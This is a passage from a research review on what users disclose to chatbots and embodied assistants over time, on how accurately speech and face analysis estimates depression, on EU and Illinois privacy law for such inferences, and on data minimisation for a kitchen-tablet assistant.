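The higher rate in long conversations is weak evidence for growing trust, because more text gives more chances to reveal something. The software split long conversations into segments of about 15,000 characters, and the average one had 5.3 segments. If each segment carried the same risk as a whole short conversation (7.9 per cent), and the segments were independent, the expected rate would be

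1 − (1 − 0.079)^5.3 ≈ 35 per cent

which is well above the 20 per cent that the software found. Disclosures probably cluster in certain conversations, so this is only a rough comparison, but length could easily account for the whole difference.

The concentration of disclosures in the last quarter is more striking, but it doesn't fit the theory very well either. Disclosure stayed almost flat for three quarters and then jumped. Under the theory, the most sensitive disclosures should also have been the most concentrated at the end, but 54 per cent of the high-risk ones came in the last quarter, compared with 64 per cent of the rest.

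Part of the jump may come from how the researchers calculated position. They divided the number of the message containing the disclosure by the total number of messages. If they counted from one, any disclosure in a single-message conversation would fall in the last quarter, even if the user had simply pasted in a long CV at the start.

People chose to share these conversations and may have held back the most private ones, so Mollaeefar and colleagues consider 8 per cent a lower bound. Three experts checked 200 conversations, and the software agreed with their majority verdict in 77.5 per cent of cases. It missed 31 of the 100 conversations with disclosures and wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 without. The software flagged only 8 per cent of the full collection, which is less than a 14 per cent false alarm rate would produce by itself. The checked sample therefore can't have been typical, and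 the true rate could be higher or lower.

The categories also measure exposure better than intimacy. They cover addresses and passwords, but none is specifically for religion, political opinion or sexual orientation. By this measure, someone who pastes in a CV discloses a lot without confiding anything.

### Three years of ChatGPT histories

Following the same people over time is a better test of the theory. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025. They came from 300 people in the United States and four European countries who requested copies of their ChatGPT histories and donated them. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they were committed users, but most of their conversations took place before they knew researchers would read them.

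GPT-4o labelled the personal data in each message and was right 79 per cent of the time in a human check. It found personal data in 35 per cent of conversations. This is far more than in the shared links, partly because Karnam and colleagues used a wider definition that included users' views and feelings.

Early on, 60 to 70 per cent of participants revealed personal data. After GPT-4o became available in May 2024, the share rose to more than 90 per cent. Individual participants' disclosures also spread over more types of personal data, and an index of this variety rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. People discussed a wider range of topics too, which fits the theory's prediction about breadth.

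Heavier use could produce much the same trend. If 35 per cent of conversations contain personal data, someone who has three conversations in a given period has about a 73 per cent chance of revealing some at least once. With six conversations, the chance is about 92 per cent. Doubling the number of conversations could therefore explain the whole rise, even if nobody became more open in each conversation.

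The product also changed. After mid-2024, the share of ChatGPT's messages that were human-like, meaning that they used phrases such as "I am glad" or otherwise presented the system as a person, rose from about 30 to 60 per cent. Users' tendency to address it like a person hardly changed. ChatGPT also suggested next steps more often, and the share of conversations in which users followed a suggestion rose from about 11 to almost 50 per cent. Users revealed personal data in 26 per cent of turns when ChatGPT's messages were human-like and 20 per cent when they were not, though this is only a correlation. Comparing new and long-standing users in the same month would help separate the effect of growing trust from that of changes to the product.

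For data protection, how much users disclose matters more than why. A company whose users tell it one more thing each month holds a fuller record of them, whether they trust it more or just use it more.

### Repeated sessions with the same system

Some experiments have kept the system constant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed 992 people who each had five daily text conversations about relationships. It randomly assigned them to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had their answers to a questionnaire, or one that had no information about them.

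Participants in all three groups rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the days went by. The number of disclosures also rose, by about 0.16 per session with the plain chatbot and 0.25 with the one that remembered them. Over the five days, the increases came to about 0.6 and 1.0 disclosures per session, from an average of roughly three. Participants' ratings did not differ between the groups, so people whose chatbot remembered them may not have noticed they were telling it more.

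This is fairly good evidence that disclosure grows with repeated use, since the model and the number of sessions were the same for everyone. But the growth was small, and the comparison of counts was exploratory. Each session also had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, and some topics may call for more personal detail.

Memory also seemed to matter in a smaller experiment with a voice agent. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, had 24 students talk to the agent for about five minutes on each of ten days. Of five ratings, including familiarity and enjoyment, only comfort with disclosing rose reliably, by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. Students who felt better remembered than usual in one session were more comfortable disclosing in the next. One student said that after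 the agent forgot their cat's name, they began treating the sessions as speaking practice rather than trying to build a relationship. The ratings measure comfort, so they don't establish that the students told the agent more.

The best evidence from a robot comes from *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), which measured what people said. Its 39 participants each talked with the humanoid robot Pepper over video ten times in five weeks. They disclosed more over time and found the robot's responses increasingly comforting. The topics were everyday ones in random order, so a drift towards more personal questions can't explain the results. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* later reported the same pattern among people caring for relatives or friends.

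Repeated use doesn't automatically increase disclosure, though. Laban and colleagues describe an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people chatted with the text chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Participants felt less friendship towards it over time, and some found it predictable after the first session. This is consistent with social penetration theory, under which people should stop opening up when an exchange is no longer rewarding. But because the theory can explain both growth and decline, it is harder to disprove.

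### Companion chatbots

The pattern should be clearest among people who use chatbots for company. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), researchers interviewed 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika over 12 weeks. The relationships formed gradually and mostly as the theory predicts, but people varied in when they began to disclose. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* followed 28 people, also for 12 weeks, and found that they talked about topics ranging from emotional problems to daily activities.

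*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of companion chatbots twice, and 439 people answered the second survey. Those who used a chatbot more intensively at the first survey disclosed more at the second. Early disclosure also predicted later disclosure, but only weakly (β = 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match if no other factor mattered).

Studies of continuing users probably overstate how much disclosure grows with use, because people who find a companion dull or intrusive tend to stop using it, leaving those for whom confiding has worked.

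The people who confide most may also be vulnerable. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) combined a survey with chat histories that users donated. Conversations with high and low disclosure covered similar themes, such as loneliness and the wish for romance, but the high-disclosure ones often contained intense personal stories. Using a chatbot for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who disclosed a lot. This doesn't show that confiding harms people, because unhappy people may have more to confide. Either way, the most revealing chats on a company's servers may belong to the people whom a leak would hurt most.

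### How earlier disclosures change an assistant's replies

If an assistant responds differently once someone has confided in it, its responses could encourage or discourage further disclosure. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether assistants' responses change after disclosure, using simulated users rather than real people. A language model played characters who disclosed on a fixed schedule, from small talk through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. The researchers generated 126 conversations for each schedule and each model they tested, then had other language models score the replies.

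The researchers compared models' replies to messages with the same depth of disclosure after different conversation histories. Of 832 comparisons across four models, 119 (14.3 per cent) showed a significant difference. The clearest differences were in whether the model accepted the user's account. For example, one character talked about focusing on work and climbing. A model praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the conversation had deepened gradually, but called it a "shield" against deep feelings when the character had been disclosing them throughout.

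After a run of deepening disclosures, 38 measures differed from those in conversations that had stayed shallow. Thirty of these differences were still detectable after the next four messages, which were shallow, although the typical effect had shrunk to 58 per cent of its original size. In one conversation, a character who had mentioned panic attacks later said only that they needed to find the instructions for a project, and GPT-5.6 Sol advised them on what to do if searching brought on another attack.

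Kwok and colleagues decided in advance what the characters would disclose, so their study provides no evidence about whether people disclose more over time. Real users who had told an assistant about their panic attacks might find it caring when the assistant brought them up later, or might regret having mentioned them. If the assistant spoke aloud, anyone else in the room would hear the reminder too.

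### Flattering answers to a virtual human

People can disclose more over time without becoming more candid. The doctoral thesis *Social Desirability Bias and Engagement in Systems Designed for Long-Term Health Tracking* (Vardoulakis, 2013) compared people who reported on their health to a virtual human with people who used a text interface. Over six weeks, socially desirable answering increased with the virtual human and decreased with text.

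The result suggests that as people get to know a virtual human, they may come to care more about its opinion. That would fit the idea that rapport can make people less candid. If they instead came to trust it more, their answers should become less guarded.

A second experiment in the thesis gives better evidence for a difference between the interfaces than for a change over time. Vardoulakis invited 375 people to report on their drinking each week for 16 weeks, either to a virtual human called Tanya or in a text survey. People considered about 3.1 drinks moderate for themselves when answering Tanya, and about 3.8 when answering the text survey. This gap appeared in the first week and stayed about the same. Reports of sensible habits, such as pacing one's drinks, rose with Tanya and fell with text, but the difference between these trends was not statistically significant.

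Participation fell from 81 per cent in the first week to 31 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the last. Drinkers assigned to Tanya completed fewer sessions than those assigned to text, which could make the remaining Tanya group look more moderate even if everyone answered truthfully. This difference can't explain the gap in the first week. It may also be informative in itself, because people with something embarrassing to report can avoid a virtual human instead of lying to it.

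These results are compatible with the increase in disclosure to Pepper, because Pepper asked open questions about everyday life, while Tanya asked for facts that could make people look bad. Someone might talk more freely each week about work and family and still understate their drinking.

### What people say they tell assistants

People predict that they will be more cautious than they appear to be in the records. In *Tapping into Key Drivers*, Kelly, White and colleagues (2025) asked 216 people to imagine giving ChatGPT health information in four situations. Participants were less willing to share highly revealing details than less revealing ones, and information about mental health than about physical health. Kelly and colleagues conclude that users are careful about what they disclose.

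In the donated histories, however, health was the most common topic, at 10.1 per cent of conversations, and mental health made up another 5.7 per cent. Personal data appeared in 51 per cent of the health conversations and more than half of the mental health conversations.

The two findings can both be true, since most people could be reluctant to discuss their mental health with ChatGPT while a minority discuss it often and in detail. The donated histories also came from frequent users who were willing to share them with researchers. But someone with chest pain or a panic attack at night wants an answer, and that need is missing when people weigh the risk of a disclosure they are only imagining. The caution people express is therefore a poor reason to assume they will protect themselves.

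Surveys about past behaviour come closer to the records. 9to5Mac's *DuckDuckGo survey highlights how much personal information users share with AI* reports that, in a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, almost one in three AI users had confided something to an AI that they would keep from relatives, friends, co-workers and doctors. The share was 56 per cent among self-described AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo sells private search and benefits from concern about privacy, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. In Shibuya's Japanese survey, about 12 per cent of respondents had told an AI something they could not tell others. The two surveys' questions and respondents differed too much to show whether Americans confide more than Japanese people do.

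### From text chat to embodied assistants

The large collections of conversations come almost entirely from typed chat, and none involve an assistant with an animated face or a robot body. The finding that carries over best to such assistants is that information accumulates with repeated use. This happened with text chatbots and with a robot on video, and much of the accumulation requires no special trust because it comes from having more conversations on more subjects. An assistant's memory may also encourage disclosure in text and speech, although the evidence for speech comes from 24 students' ratings.

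The figures from text chat don't apply to spoken conversations with animated characters. Many disclosures in the shared links came from people giving a chatbot documents, addresses or login details for a task, and few people would read a CV aloud to an animated character. The proportion of disclosures that occur in the last quarter of a spoken conversation is unknown.

It is also unclear whether people will tell embodied assistants more or less overall. In Fang and colleagues' randomised study of ChatGPT, people disclosed less by voice than by text. In the donated histories, however, users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2 per cent of audio turns, compared with 13.7 per cent of other turns, and companion turns were the most likely to contain personal data. People who want company may choose voice, or voice may make a chatbot feel more like a companion. Either way, an embodied assistant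 could collect less private information in an average conversation but more over a year, if its users treat it as a companion and talk to it every day.

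## What a camera and a microphone reveal beyond the words

When someone tells an assistant "I'm fine", its microphone and camera also record how long the person hesitated, how their voice sounded and whether they looked away. Software can use the recording to estimate whether the person is depressed.

The assistant's operator may therefore hold the words the user chose to say, the hesitation and averted eyes the user revealed unintentionally, and an estimate of depression that software inferred. The user may not know the estimate exists. Because software can infer it from the words alone, guarding one's tone and expression doesn't necessarily prevent it.

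### From a recording to a score

Much of the research on such estimates uses interviews with Ellie, the virtual interviewer from the 2014 experiment. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the collection that contains these interviews. The part that researchers use most has 189 interviews in which a hidden operator controlled Ellie, and an extended version has 275. Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on how often they had experienced each of eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 24, and 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

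Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, built a system that estimates this total from the extended collection. It first identifies who is speaking and removes the interviewer's turns. Speech recognition supplies the text, but it makes mistakes. When Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, automatically transcribed the same participants' speech, they found about 15 errors per 100 words.

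Other programs estimate pitch from the repeating pattern in the sound wave, loudness from the wave's size, and speaking speed and pauses from the timing of words. OpenFace, a program that analyzes video, locates points on the face and uses them to estimate head position, gaze direction and the strength of small muscle movements, such as a raised chin.

SIGMA turns each stretch of speech into three lists of numbers, one each for the words, the sound and the face. A neural network combines the lists from the whole interview, estimates the person's answer to each of the eight questions and adds them up. A commercial assistant that used this method could store the total, or a label such as "possible depression", in the user's record.

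The total estimates how the person would have answered a questionnaire, so it isn't a diagnosis. A company that wanted this information could ask the eight questions instead, and the user would then know that it had the answers.

### Whether manner reveals illness

SIGMA's estimates depended almost entirely on the words. Tang and colleagues measured their agreement with the questionnaire on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Text alone scored 0.746, and text, sound and video together scored 0.762. Sound alone scored 0.002 and video alone 0.016. Shuffling the sound measurements between participants changed none of the combined system's predictions, while shuffling the transcripts changed more than 80 per cent.

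The training partly explains this, because the network learned from text first and the text part then stayed fixed. The sound and face measurements also summarized whole utterances, which could hide a brief grimace or a catch in the voice, so better measurements might reveal more.

Some earlier systems that seemed to detect depression from sound or video alone may have been detecting the length of the interview. Researchers often pad shorter recordings with zeros to make them all the same length, and a network that processes the zeros can infer how long the person talked. Tang and colleagues found that the number of utterances alone gave an agreement of 0.14. Networks that processed the padding reached about 0.2 from sound or video.

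*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) examined pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length in the 189 interviews and 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. No measure correlated above about 0.15 with the severity of depression or post-traumatic stress. Day-to-day changes in a person's voice were almost unrelated to changes in their symptoms. The study rules out correlations of 0.30 or more, but a correlation of 0.20 is still possible in the diaries.

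The same measurements were very stable for each speaker. In a separate set of podcast recordings, 10 to 20 words were enough to measure someone's usual pitch and loudness fairly consistently. These features may therefore be a better guide to who is speaking than to how that person feels.

In one study, people with depression paused for longer than healthy people when telling a negative story, mostly because their stories were longer. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) asked 64 patients with depression and 71 healthy people at two German clinics to tell a positive and a negative story. In the negative story, patients paused for an average of 47 seconds in total, compared with 17 seconds for healthy people. But the patients' stories lasted 81 seconds on average, compared with 31, so pauses took up about 58 per cent of the average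 patient's story and 56 per cent of the average healthy person's.

A virtual interviewer might also change what people's faces reveal, for instance if they relax when no person is in front of them. *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* (Takemoto, Aispuriete and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 Latvian speakers, 12 of whom had symptoms of depression. An animated character and a human on a screen each asked every participant about neutral topics such as gardening and negative ones such as loneliness. Participants' facial expressions, gaze and reported emotions did not differ significantly between the two interviewers.

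This doesn't show that a virtual human and a live person have the same effect. The "human" was a recorded video, and the questions needed only a yes or no. Two researchers also sat in the room throughout, so participants had the same real audience in both conditions. With 27 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Participants without depression symptoms showed more of the muscle movement that makes dimples, averaging 0.86 on a five-point scale against 0.34 for those with symptoms. Takemoto and colleagues suggest that the participants without symptoms may have been bored. If so, a program that treated the movement as a sign of good mental health would be responding to boredom.

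### How often the estimates are wrong

SIGMA has the best published results on the extended collection, but in its final test of 56 people, it missed 10 of the 21 who had questionnaire totals of 10 or more. Three of the people it missed had totals between 16 and 19. It tends to pull estimates towards the middle of the scale, so people with moderate or fairly severe symptoms look healthier than they are.

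Over five training runs, SIGMA caught an average of 59 per cent of affected people (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90 per cent of unaffected people (its specificity). The test included only 21 affected people, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 per cent.

Depression is probably less common among users of an ordinary assistant than in this group. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users would screen positive on the questionnaire. SIGMA's rates would then give

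100 × 0.59 = 59 correct flags, and 900 × (1 − 0.90) = 90 false alarms

About 60 per cent of the flagged users would not have screened positive on the questionnaire, and the system would miss 41 users who would have. A clinician could follow up a flag with a proper interview, but a company that used the flag to choose advertisements or adjust an assistant's tone probably wouldn't check it.

Pooled results from other studies look somewhat better. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 studies, many of which tried several methods. Average sensitivity was 63 per cent for the studies' worst results and 84 per cent for their best, and specificity ranged from 60 to 83 per cent. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of spoken or written language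 and found a sensitivity of 76 per cent. But Maran and colleagues judged almost half of their studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and a third of the studies relied on the interviews with Ellie. Some of the better figures probably come from easier tests.

### New voices and new clinics

Each of the 189 interviews is with a different participant, labelled either depressed or not. Researchers often cut the recordings into short segments, and a common mistake is to put segments from the same person in both the training and test data. This makes the test much too easy, because a program can recognise the voice and repeat the label without detecting any sign of depression.

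Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much more accurately programs detect depression from speech when they have been trained on the same speakers. They tested programs on segments from 38 people, with or without other segments from the same people in the training data, and kept the amount of training data constant. One program was right 97.65 per cent of the time when its training data included the speakers and 58.74 per cent when it didn't. Across all the programs, accuracy on new speakers ranged from about 54 to 70 per cent. About 70 per cent of the people in the full collection were not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone as not depressed could do about as well.

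*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) found the same problem in a test on Mandarin speech. It reported AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.933 when the training data included the speakers being tested, but 0.706 when the speakers were new.

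A personal assistant hears the same user every day. If it learned to associate that user's voice with depression, it might keep reporting depression after they had recovered. Its results could look accurate for months because most people's condition doesn't change much from day to day.

Combining recordings from several places can create a similar shortcut. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) used five collections with 590 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian. The share of people with depression ranged from 11 to 52 per cent between collections. A program could identify the source of a recording more than 97 per cent of the time, and predicting depression from the source alone gave an AUC of 0.697. When the researchers tested programs on a collection left out of training, the AUC fell to between 0.43 and 0.48,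 no better than guessing.

Changing clinics within one country also reduced accuracy. In an earlier study at a clinic in Aachen, Menne and colleagues separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.93. They then trained a program on the Aachen recordings and tested it on 39 people in Oldenburg, where the AUC was 0.63. The program flagged 19 of the 20 patients but also 13 of the 19 healthy people. A model that used only age, sex and years of education did slightly better, at 0.67, and a depression questionnaire scored 0.82.

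Some measures of vocal roughness were higher among patients in Aachen but lower among patients in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues think differences in recording conditions are the reason. If so, assistants could have the same problem, because people use them on many devices and in rooms with different acoustics.

### What the interviewer's questions reveal

Programs can also find information about a participant in the interviewer's half of the conversation. Watawana and colleagues trained some programs only on participants' answers and others only on the lines of the interviewer, Ellie. They scored the programs with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On the interviews they used to develop the programs, the better program that read only Ellie's lines scored 0.88, while its counterpart that read only the answers scored 0.85.

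The programs that used Ellie's lines relied heavily on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?", and her next questions depended on the answer. The advantage of using her lines over the participants' answers was less consistent on the final test interviews, where one program did better with the answers. Still, an interviewer's questions can reveal something about the answers. A company that deletes a user's words but keeps the assistant's questions may still hold sensitive information about that user.

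Few voice-screening systems have had a realistic test. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) included only evaluations that used clinicians' assessments, not just questionnaires. The 37 it reviewed had a median of 118 participants. Researchers tested the system on an independent set of recordings in 32 per cent of these evaluations, and in real-world conditions in 8 per cent.

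Companies have marketed this kind of screening anyway. Kintsugi sold software that analysed 20 seconds of a patient's voice during a telehealth call. In its slides, the company described the process as "invisible to the patient" and said a double-blind study had compared the software with clinicians' interviews. Kintsugi later closed its commercial business and decided to make its core work open source, so other developers may build on it.

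### Biometric data and health data in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person's face or voice is personal data. It becomes biometric data only when technical processing of the person's physical or behavioural characteristics makes it possible to identify them uniquely, for example by creating a voiceprint. The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data apply to biometric data when an organisation processes it to identify someone.

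Software that measures a smile or a pause without trying to identify anyone may fall outside the stricter biometric rules. But this depends on what the company does with the measurements, and it could later decide to use them to identify people. Several of the programs that Yeh, Sun and colleagues trained to detect depression could also recognise more than 90 per cent of the speakers whose voices they had processed before.

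Under the GDPR, an estimate of whether someone is depressed is health data because it reveals something about their mental health, whether it comes from their voice, their face or their words. A company may not process health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it said that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company can't avoid these rules by arguing that its depression scores are often wrong.

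The status of a recording that nobody has analysed is less clear. Someone could try to infer an illness from almost any recording of a voice, but treating every recording as health data would bring ordinary phone messages under the strictest rules. The company's purpose and the content of the conversation are probably the best guides. A recorded mental health interview, for example, contains health information even if no software analyses the speaker's voice.

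### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not allow anyone to be identified. Software that infers sadness from a voice or facial expression can therefore count as emotion recognition even if it cannot identify the person.

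Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer normally can't give staff an assistant that tracks their mood from their tone of voice. The ban doesn't cover a companion that people use at home. For uses that remain legal, the Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the date from which organisations must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them.

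The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the duty to inform people.

The definition fits the evidence poorly. SIGMA got nearly all its information from the words, but according to the Commission's guidelines on the ban, software that infers emotions from written text isn't using biometric data, so the rules on emotion recognition don't apply to it. An employer could therefore break the ban by monitoring workers' sadness through their voices, but not through their typed messages, although the GDPR would still apply to those. It is less clear how the rules treat software that transcribes speech and then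 analyses only the transcript.

It's also uncertain whether depression counts as an emotion under the Act. Its introductory text gives sadness and shame as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Depression is an illness, but a program may detect it partly by inferring sadness.

### The Illinois biometric statute

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain its purpose in writing and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A 2024 amendment stopped people from claiming separately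 for each repeated scan.

A photograph or sound recording isn't a biometric identifier under this law, and neither is a mood score based on a transcript. Face tracking is harder to classify, because programs such as OpenFace map points on the face to measure expressions, which might count as a scan of face geometry. In another case against Meta, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the law doesn't cover face data that cannot identify a person. The law also exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting. It mainly protects people against misuse of data that can identify them, and gives them much less protection against guesses about how they feel.

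### Rules for inference

In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that privacy law should govern what companies infer as well as what they collect. He gives the example of a user who never says she is lonely or depressed, but whose tone, hesitation and recurring themes suggest it. He proposes asking whether a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to influence the user's behaviour.

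The EU's rules on health data and emotion recognition already cover some inferences, so the gap there is narrower than his argument may suggest. But his questions would also apply to inferences from words, which the AI Act's emotion rules don't cover. The questions make sense even though current systems are often wrong, because a mistaken inference can lead a company to treat a healthy person as ill, and an accurate one can still expose something the user wanted to hide.

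Such rules would be hard to enforce. A screening product generates a score that an inspector can look for, but a conversational assistant may respond to sadness without storing a label for it. In the simulations by Kwok and colleagues, earlier disclosures changed how models answered later messages, and this didn't require a separate record that the user was vulnerable.

Companies could also claim that almost any inference about mood is necessary. An assistant has to notice that someone is upset to reply kindly, and a user may want it to. But a company could also use the same inference to find the moment when that user is most likely to buy something. A rule would have to distinguish between these uses, even though the system detects the mood the same way for both.

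Users can't easily complain about inferences they don't know about. Even if they find out, correcting a false label may mean giving the company more information about their health.

A regulator could test an assistant by submitting the same words many times in a cheerful voice and a flat one, then comparing the replies. Consistent differences would show that tone affects how the assistant treats people. The test wouldn't detect a score that the company infers from tone and then stores or sells without changing the conversation, so the regulator would also need access to databases and contracts. Rules against storing or sharing such scores would be easier to enforce than a rule against inferring them, because storage and sharing are more likely to leave records.

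## Data minimisation: what an embodied assistant needs to collect

Data minimisation applies when a company decides which cameras and microphones to use and what to do with their output. Rules on storing and sharing data only matter once the company has the data. If the company never makes a recording, nobody can steal it or order the company to hand it over.

### The legal test

Article 5 of the GDPR (EUR-Lex) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for an organisation's purposes. The organisation must specify those purposes and be able to show that it complies. Under Recital 39 (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*), organisations should process personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". The UK has kept this principle, and its regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum data they need and hold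 no more.

Under data minimisation, the amount of data that may be collected depends on the purpose. The principle sets no absolute limit, according to *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing. A sleep clinic may have good reason to film a patient all night. Even one extra question may be more than a ticket seller needs to ask. According to Legiscope, a compliance company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that a rail operator could not make customers state whether they were Mr or Ms to buy a ticket.

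Organisations also have to build minimisation in when they choose how to process data, according to VBB's *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a law firm's summary. A company designing an assistant could do this in four steps:

1. Name the purpose, precisely enough to tell whether the assistant has achieved it.
2. List every data stream, including anything software infers.
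3. For each stream, ask whether the purpose would fail without it.
4. If it would, choose the least revealing form that still works.

The first step matters most. "Improving the user's experience" could justify collecting almost anything, because no one can say when it would fail.

### One evening conversation

Suppose a woman talks to an animated assistant on a kitchen tablet for ten minutes. She asks it to set an alarm and to help her ask her manager if she can leave early on Thursday. She mentions that she is taking her brother to chemotherapy and has hardly slept. Her husband is on the phone behind her.

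At 30 frames a second, the camera produces 18,000 images in ten minutes, showing her face, her kitchen and perhaps her husband. Neither of her requests needs any of them, since she could have made both by telephone. The best reason to use the camera is turn-taking, since seeing that her lips are still moving could help the assistant avoid interrupting her, especially with another voice in the room. The software needs to produce only a yes or no for that. Ten answers a second would come to 6,000 over the whole conversation, which would fit in 750 bytes.

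Even that small record would show how long she paused, and some researchers have used pause length to look for depression. The tablet should therefore overwrite each answer once it is no longer needed.

| Data stream | What her requests need | What the tablet can do itself | What it can delete at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | At most, a signal that she is speaking | Work out the signal from each image | Every image, and the signal after each turn |
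| Sound | Her words | Filter out her husband's voice and transcribe hers | The recording, after transcription |
| Transcript | Her requests and enough context to follow them | Remove details before sending text to a server | Details that neither request needs |
| Mood estimate | Nothing | Nothing, since it need not make one | Any estimate that other software produces |
| Memory note | The alarm time, and anything she asks it to remember | Store the note and show it to her | Her brother's illness and her poor sleep, unless she wants them kept |

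The table describes one conversation with two modest purposes. If she had asked for help with her sleep, the assistant would have needed to know that she was sleeping poorly. Once the recording is deleted, nobody can check whether the assistant misheard the alarm time. The assistant could reduce the risk of setting the wrong time by repeating it back to her.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gives similar advice in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). It advises companies not to analyse a user's voice for signs of mental state, disease or life circumstances, and recommends considering technology that removes background noise, which can include other people's voices. By default, a privacy-friendly assistant would use data only to carry out requests and keep neither voice recordings nor a list of commands.

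### Processing sound and images on the device

According to the EDPB, a typical voice assistant temporarily stores a few seconds of sound on the device and checks it for the wake-up phrase. It sends no sound from the device until it detects the phrase. A camera could work the same way, with software measuring each image and then overwriting it.

Measurements are less revealing than images only if they are coarse. A detailed map of someone's facial movements could still be used to guess their health or identity, just as some programs trained to detect depression from voices could also recognise the speakers. A yes-or-no signal of whether someone is speaking carries far less information than a facial map or a voice measurement.

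In 2021, most assistants still sent speech to remote servers after the wake-up phrase, though some companies were developing ways to process part of it locally. A tablet that transcribes speech itself can keep the woman's voice, her husband's call and the sounds of the house off the server. However, a system that removes names from the transcript may miss one that speech recognition has misspelled.

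Transcribing speech on the device protects a user's voice, but it does less to protect information about their mood, because a server that receives the full transcript still gets most of what a depression detector like SIGMA uses.

### Removing details before they leave the device

A second program on the device can edit the transcript before sending it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) points out that once data leave the device, developers struggle to respect individual preferences about what is sensitive, and users have to trust everyone who handles the data.

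*Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses a language model on the user's own computer to edit requests. The model identifies the subject and task, sorts sensitive details into those the task needs and those it doesn't, then removes or rewords the unneeded ones. The woman's request might become "I need to leave work early on Thursday to take a relative to an appointment. How should I ask my manager?" The user can accept the new version, edit it or go back to the original.

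Ngong and colleagues used a large model to check 11,305 single-message conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and found clear cases of unneeded sensitive details in 2,849, about a quarter. They then tested three much smaller models as editors. The large model scored their edits between 0.80 and 0.86 for both privacy and usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter automatic comparison of the details put usefulness at 0.51 to 0.61, partly because it penalised harmless rewording.

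They also asked 24 people to judge 20 pairs of requests, and report that 76.2 per cent preferred the edited versions. Everyone agreed that the edits had removed the unneeded details, and 85.7 per cent thought the necessary ones remained. The survey's percentages fit 21 people, not 24, so some answers may be missing.

A harder test gave less encouraging results. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, labelled the necessary and unnecessary sensitive details in 3,167 requests, including medical exam questions with irrelevant private facts added. They trained a small editing model using the following score:

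score = −1 if any unneeded sensitive detail survives; otherwise, (share of needed details kept)^α × brevity factor

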